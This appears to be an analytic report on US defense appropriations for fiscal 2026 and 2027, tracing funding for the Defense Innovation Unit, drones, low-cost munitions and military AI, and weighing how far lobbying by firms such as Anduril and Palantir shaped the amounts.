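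Congress also divided up more of the money itself. Of the $381 million that it added to DIU's research lines for fiscal 2026, only about $90 million had no stated purpose. The tables in the final agreement between the House and Senate Appropriations Committees assign the other $291 million to particular projects. Some labels are broad, such as "Marine Corps priorities". Others are specific: $40 million for mass production of long-range drones, $30 million for cheap long-range munitions, and $4 million for a small electric unmanned boat. Calvert had wanted DIU's director to choose the projects. By fiscal 2026 DIU's budget also included ordinary congressional additions, which a company could lobby for as it would on any other research line.

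In the same agreement, negotiators refused the Army's request to move up to $50 million into or out of a procurement line, and up to $25 million for a research line, without notifying Congress. They kept the limit at $15 million. They also found no "new or compelling justification" for a single color of money, one of the ideas that Sankar had recommended exploring, but approved all 13 mergers of budget lines that the Army had requested. House appropriators seem to have been willing to accept flexibility in a fund whose size they set, but not across the whole Pentagon budget. They also argued that unplanned transfers hurt companies, because a program that loses money midyear may fall behind.

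New entrants gained more from the agreement's weapons provisions. The negotiators added money to speed up cheap munitions from new entrants and told the Pentagon to plan for certifying their products faster. They reserved $500 million for the solid rocket motor industry, including $150 million to qualify and test second suppliers. Anduril lists rocket motors in its lobbying reports, but the agreement does not single out any supplier. The traditional primes also did well, with more than $6.3 billion provided for 13 critical munitions, including Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles.

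### Report language for fiscal 2026

In House Report 119-162, written in June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee supported commercial technology but did not adopt all of the industry's case. It praised a plan to make commercial solutions openings the default way of buying software. In these openings, the Pentagon describes a problem and companies propose products that might solve it. The committee also wanted DIU to keep direct access to the Pentagon's leaders. But in the same passage it warned against decisions that would tie the Pentagon to one vendor for hardware or software. Sankar had treated fear of such "vendor lock" as a poor excuse for avoiding commercial products.

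The committee was just as careful about intellectual property rights, which determine whether the Pentagon can hire another firm to repair or change a product. Companies generally want to keep their code and designs. The committee took a middle position by favoring rights tailored to each purchase and designs with replaceable parts. It also promised to help find resources for the officials who negotiate data rights.

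The committee recommended $494.9 million for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's program for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, and nearly $3.2 billion for Next Generation Air Dominance, the service's effort to build its next fighter. Autonomy had a secure place in the bill by then, but crewed aircraft still received far more money.

The passage urging the Navy to explore fixed-price commercial acquisition software reads most like a vendor's product description. The committee wanted software that could find supply chain risks, replace obsolete parts, check for foreign ownership, scout for new technology and help the Navy use small businesses. This list is detailed enough that a vendor may well have suggested some of it. However, the committee noted that some program managers already used such tools and praised them for it, so the idea could equally have come from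 a Navy office.

Lobbying disclosures don't settle whether Palantir tried to influence the wording. Its filing for the third quarter of 2025 lists subjects under H.R. 4016, the bill that this language accompanied, but none of them concerns Navy supply chains. The filing also covers the months after the committee had published the passage, so any lobbying to influence the wording would have had to happen earlier.

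In a less noticed passage, the committee called for a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a group of factories that would make commercial goods in peacetime and weapons in wartime. It specified "artificial intelligence (AI)-driven additive manufacturing factories", meaning automated 3D printing plants, and recommended more than $131.7 million to start the network. It wanted the Pentagon to plan to qualify the first factory in fiscal 2026. The final law provided $177.4 million. Neither this passage nor the Navy passage named a company, but the funding was worth much more to a company that runs such a factory than the Navy passage's encouragement was to software vendors.

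### The 2025 reconciliation law

DIU's largest source of money in fiscal 2026 was the reconciliation law of July 2025. The final fiscal 2026 tables show that this law provided $1,025.2 million for DIU's research lines, while the regular act provided $429.5 million. Reconciliation thus supplied about 70 percent of the combined amount.

The Pentagon requested no regular funding for DIU's main research line, but the reconciliation law gave that line $869.2 million. The administration had counted $113.3 billion of reconciliation money as part of its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials probably left the line out of the regular request because they expected the reconciliation law to fund it, not because they wanted to close DIU. A count of congressional additions based only on the regular request would not account for this.

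Another military AI program, the Pentagon's joint command-and-control experiments, received $275 million from the reconciliation law and $297.8 million from the regular act. Sankar had described Maven as the foundation of that effort, but the tables do not show how much of the money, if any, went to Palantir.

The reconciliation law came closer to the flexible funding that companies wanted than anything Calvert's subcommittee had passed. The Pentagon can commit the money until September 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some provisions do not specify whether it is for research, procurement or construction. Congress also published no explanatory statement tying each provision to a funding line, so the Pentagon had to make those choices in its own spending plans. That gave companies seeking a share a reason to lobby Pentagon officials as well as Congress.

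In the final fiscal 2026 agreement, appropriators complained that the Pentagon had not provided complete budget details for $23 billion of reconciliation money for Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, and that they could not oversee the money properly. The Pentagon also reported $26.6 billion in shortfalls caused by mismatches between its budget request and the reconciliation law. The appropriators wrote that they could not fully fund most of those needs in the regular appropriations act.

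## The fiscal 2027 bill and the evidence of influence on it

The dispute over reconciliation money continued into fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that lawmakers in both parties questioned the administration's plan to fund major defense technology programs through reconciliation. Calvert's bill, H.R. 9495, contained the regular appropriations.

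### From the June markup to December

The subcommittee marked up the bill behind closed doors on June 11, 2026, so outsiders could not watch members debate the amounts. More is known about the full committee's June 24 meeting, which ended in the 34 to 27 vote. The committee adopted Calvert's package of technical changes to the bill and report by voice vote. Such packages are convenient for members' late requests because nobody votes on each item separately. Republicans also passed their own package, 32 to 25, and rejected a series of Democratic amendments.

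According to the committee's announcement, one of the rejected amendments would have "stifled AI innovation". That is how the amendment's opponents described it, and the announcement gives neither the sponsor nor the text. The amendment could have restricted autonomous weapons, surveillance or something else.

Calvert reported the bill to the House on June 26 with House Report 119-715, according to the title page of the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). At the start of September, LegiScan's *US HB9495* (2026) still listed the bill's latest action as its June 26 placement on the Union Calendar, where bills wait for a floor vote.

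The Senate was slower. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee postponed markups of other spending bills for the fourth time in late June, after Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, went into the hospital. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five draft bills, including the defense bill, on November 16, six weeks into the fiscal year.

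Neither chamber had finished the 12 annual spending bills by the end of November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March". On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining a stopgap with the annual defense policy bill. But the two parties had not agreed on a full-year defense budget (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

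Another stopgap spending bill could delay the House bill's first purchases of low-cost munitions from new entrants. H.R. 9495 will expire if Congress does not enact it before the current session ends in early January, though negotiators could reuse its funding figures in a new bill.

### What the committees funded

The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provides $1.1 billion for DIU, slightly more than DIU received in fiscal 2024, and $600 million for APFIT, twice what the House offered that year. It also provides $1 billion for DAWG and $977 million to buy the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The summary promises "maximum support" for applied AI, one of six technology areas it lists, but gives no amount. It also omits the Pentagon's requests for these programs, so it doesn't show which amounts are congressional adds. The funding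 tables in the committee report should include that comparison.

*Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to give more military users access to Palantir's Maven Smart System. This is the Pentagon's largest known request for a new entrant's product, and it exceeds what the House provided for DIU or DAWG. The House summary does not list Maven separately.

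The Senate committee's draft has almost the same total as the House bill but divides it differently. The table uses the two committees' summaries and, for the Senate total, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

| Item | House committee, June | Senate committee draft, November |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bill | $1.072 trillion | $1.073 trillion |
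| All procurement | $248.3 billion | $285.6 billion |
| All research and development | $221.0 billion | $203 billion |
| Shipbuilding | $56.7 billion | $42 billion |
| New entrants' munitions | $836 million | $1.9 billion |
| DAWG | $1 billion | $3 billion in additional money |
| Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (defense against small drones) | $1.4 billion | $2 billion in additional money |

The munitions figures cover different lists of weapons, and the Senate's "additional" sums may not be full totals, so the last three rows show only roughly how far apart the committees are.

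Senate appropriators recommended about $92 billion above the regular request for priorities that include munitions and drones, but their total was within about $25 million of the request. They must therefore have cut or postponed roughly $92 billion elsewhere. For example, they paid for several ships in installments, partly to free money for munitions. A drone maker seeking a larger funding line is competing with shipyards as well as with other drone makers.

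### Who stands to gain

Of the $836 million for low-cost munitions in the House bill, the Air Force would get $355 million for its Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, the Army $325 million for low-cost hypersonic weapons and the Navy $156 million for similar weapons. Anduril, which makes a line of cheap cruise missiles called Barracuda, is a natural contender for the Air Force money. Castelion, a young company founded by former SpaceX employees, is probably well placed for the hypersonic money because its Blackbeard missile is designed to be cheap.

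The summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans comes closer to singling out a company. It lists Castelion's ground-launched Blackbeard missile among the new munitions to buy. It also includes another $118 million for the Army's Blackbeard program, partly to fit the missile to HIMARS, a rocket launcher made by Lockheed Martin, and an additional $48 million to put Blackbeard on the F-16. The summary shows that senators chose to fund a particular product, but not whether Castelion, the Army or a senator proposed the amounts.

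Anduril and General Atomics built the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes, and Shield AI and RTX supplied software to fly them. Because RTX is a traditional prime, the $977 million is not simply a victory for new entrants. RTX also makes the Coyote, a small drone that intercepts other drones, and the Senate draft adds $220 million for more Coyotes.

The primes would still receive far more missile funding than new entrants. The House bill provides $10.6 billion for established weapons such as Lockheed Martin's PAC-3 interceptor and RTX's Tomahawk, nearly 13 times what it provides for the new low-cost munitions. The Senate draft provides $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts on nine established munitions, about 21 times its amount for new entrants. Much of the gap between the chambers exists because the Senate committee used the annual bill to fund weapons that the administration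 wanted to fund through reconciliation.

New entrants may value the House bill's multiyear authority as much as the money. It would let the Pentagon commit to buying their munitions for several years under one contract, which gives a company and its investors a reason to build a factory. The Senate committee was more cautious, warning the Pentagon against using multiyear contracts for everything, especially for programs without a mature design or "proven production ability". The committee named no company, but its warning applies more to a startup's first missile than to an established one like the Tomahawk.

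The House bill also mandates a "modular open systems approach", which means building a weapon from separate parts with shared technical standards, so that the military can replace one part without buying the whole system again. The committee says this will protect competition. Shield AI, which sells flight software for other companies' aircraft, could benefit, as could small suppliers of sensors and radios. Prime contractors that control the designs of older weapons could lose repair and upgrade work. The rule could also hurt Palantir or Anduril if it made their software easier to replace.

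The open-systems requirement doesn't clearly favor new entrants as a group. A requirement that helps Shield AI sell software for an Anduril aircraft could also help RTX replace that software with its own. Federal law already requires open systems for major weapons programs, so much depends on how broadly the Pentagon applies this requirement and which exceptions it allows.

### DAWG as a test of influence

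DAWG is a good test because it deals only with drones and autonomous weapons, and both committees give a figure for it. To show that lobbying changed its budget, an investigator would need the Pentagon's regular request, the committee's mark, evidence that connects a company to the difference, and the amount sought through reconciliation.

The House committee describes its $1 billion as support for autonomous systems but does not say whether the subcommittee added to the regular request, cut it or matched it. If the subcommittee matched it, the simplest explanation is that appropriators accepted the Pentagon's number, as they did for F-35 purchases. Lobbying could still have mattered if a company persuaded the Pentagon to ask for the money or the subcommittee not to cut it. Anduril's lobbying report for that quarter lists the Defense Department and the White House budget office among its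 contacts. But a match would not show whether lobbying had any effect.

The Senate's $3 billion looks more like a congressional add, since Republicans on the committee call it "additional". They say they wanted to build more drone work into the annual budget. But the administration had put low-cost autonomous systems in its reconciliation request, so at least part of the $3 billion probably replaces money that the Pentagon already wanted. That part would look like Congress's own idea if the Senate draft were compared only with the regular request.

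The Senate committee's general argument for such changes was that one-time money gives companies a poor basis for long-term investment, and that a stopgap spending bill does not extend programs funded through reconciliation. It also noted that the Pentagon had committed only about half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. New entrants make a similar case for steady demand, so the committee's reasoning could reflect successful lobbying, but it is equally consistent with appropriators defending their control over annual spending.

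Lobbying reports can add little to this, because an entry as broad as Anduril's could cover DAWG, Collaborative Combat Aircraft or drones bought through DIU. A search for DAWG by its full name alone, without the acronym, could miss reports because the Senate summary calls it the Defense Autonomous "Working" Group. The Senate also spread the new money across the military services, so a company could pursue it without mentioning DAWG.

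### Other reasons for an add

The Pentagon sometimes changes its mind after sending its budget to Congress. The Air Force planned to cancel the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar plane made by Boeing, in fiscal 2027, but Pentagon leaders later signaled that they would request money for it in a budget amendment. House appropriators provided almost $1.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*. This is a large increase over the original request and benefits one prime contractor, but the Pentagon wanted it by the time the committee acted.

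Wars can have the same effect. Calvert said that recent conflicts had shown an urgent need for munitions and new technology, and Senate appropriators wrote that military operations in 2026 had exposed low stocks and slow purchases of innovative products. Companies may have used the same examples in their meetings, but members could also have learned of them from the news or from commanders.

Calvert's own views are another explanation for the DIU and APFIT funding, since he had backed both for years. He also prioritized the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, which would receive $100 million. Companies may have strengthened his views or supplied him with details, but they would not have needed to win him over in 2026.

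Members also want to protect jobs in their states and districts. The Senate draft provides $1.9 billion for a second destroyer, and one of the two shipyards that build these ships is in Maine, the home state of the committee's chair, Susan Collins. The shipyard's lobbyists, its workers and the Navy can all want the same ship, so it is hard to attribute the funding to any one of them. Members with new drone factories in their districts have the same incentive.

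Breaking Defense's account of the House bill reports the amounts by service and program but does not trace any of them to a company's request. Doing so would require evidence such as a request form with the final number on it or an aide willing to describe where a paragraph came from.

### Research on the returns to lobbying

Researchers can also measure influence statistically, though the best-known study concerns universities. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), by the economists John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman, compares universities' lobbying spending with the earmarks they received. A university that expects an earmark may lobby more, so the study uses statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the lobbying.

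One study found that universities' returns on lobbying depended on who represented them in Congress. Those with a representative on the House Appropriations Committee received an average of about $20 to $36 in earmarks for each dollar they spent on lobbying. For those with a senator on the Senate Appropriations Committee, the return was about $11 to $17. For universities with neither, it was close to zero.

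This is good evidence that lobbying can influence appropriations, and that a friendly member on the right committee makes a large difference. The dollar figures do not apply to defense technology. The economists could match each university's lobbying spending with its earmarks, but a company that lobbies for an add may lose the contract to a competitor. A comparable study would need defense companies' lobbying spending on each bill and members' requests to the defense subcommittee, and neither has to be made public.

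### The "Funding Palantir" memo

A company can also gain from money that Congress has already provided. On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo titled "Funding Palantir". In it, he told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027 and to work with the military branches on options through December 2028.

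Vincent reported that the memo did not identify the products or the accounts that would pay for them. Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its prime contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions. Two unnamed sources said Business Operators for National Defense, a program that places private-sector executives in the military's purchasing system, had influenced the decision.

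A Pentagon official, who also asked not to be named, called the memo "standard practice" and said the department issued similar ones for many companies. The official would not explain what the money would buy or give another example of such a memo. Without another example, it is hard to assess whether Palantir received ordinary treatment.

Feinberg signed the memo six weeks after the House committee approved its bill, and the memo's first spending period ran well into a fiscal year for which Congress had not yet passed a budget. The Pentagon may not need Congress's approval if existing funding lines already cover this kind of service. The memo is direct evidence of an official decision to fund Palantir by name, which the House summary does not provide, but it does not show that Palantir lobbied for the decision.

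### The subcommittee after the election

Democrats won the House in November and will hold at least 260 seats (Parks, 2026, *Democrats hit 260 House seats after Minnesota flip*). Calvert kept his seat by defeating a fellow Republican, Young Kim (ABC News, 2026, *Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House*), but he will lose the subcommittee chairmanship in January. McCollum is his most likely successor. She is the subcommittee's senior Democrat and chaired it from 2021 to 2023, and CBS News projected her re-election.

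The Senate side will change too. Democrats won control of the chamber, and McConnell did not run again. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate defense subcommittee, is due to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026).

If Congress passes a stopgap that runs into February or March, Democrats will lead both chambers when negotiators settle the fiscal 2027 amounts. In June, McCollum objected to the bill's total and its cost to education and diplomacy, not to DIU or drones in particular. Democratic lawmakers have also signaled that they oppose the administration's full $1.5 trillion defense request. If they reject the reconciliation part, the AI and drone programs in it will have to compete for money in the annual bill, and companies will have more reason to lobby the subcommittee that writes the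 House draft.
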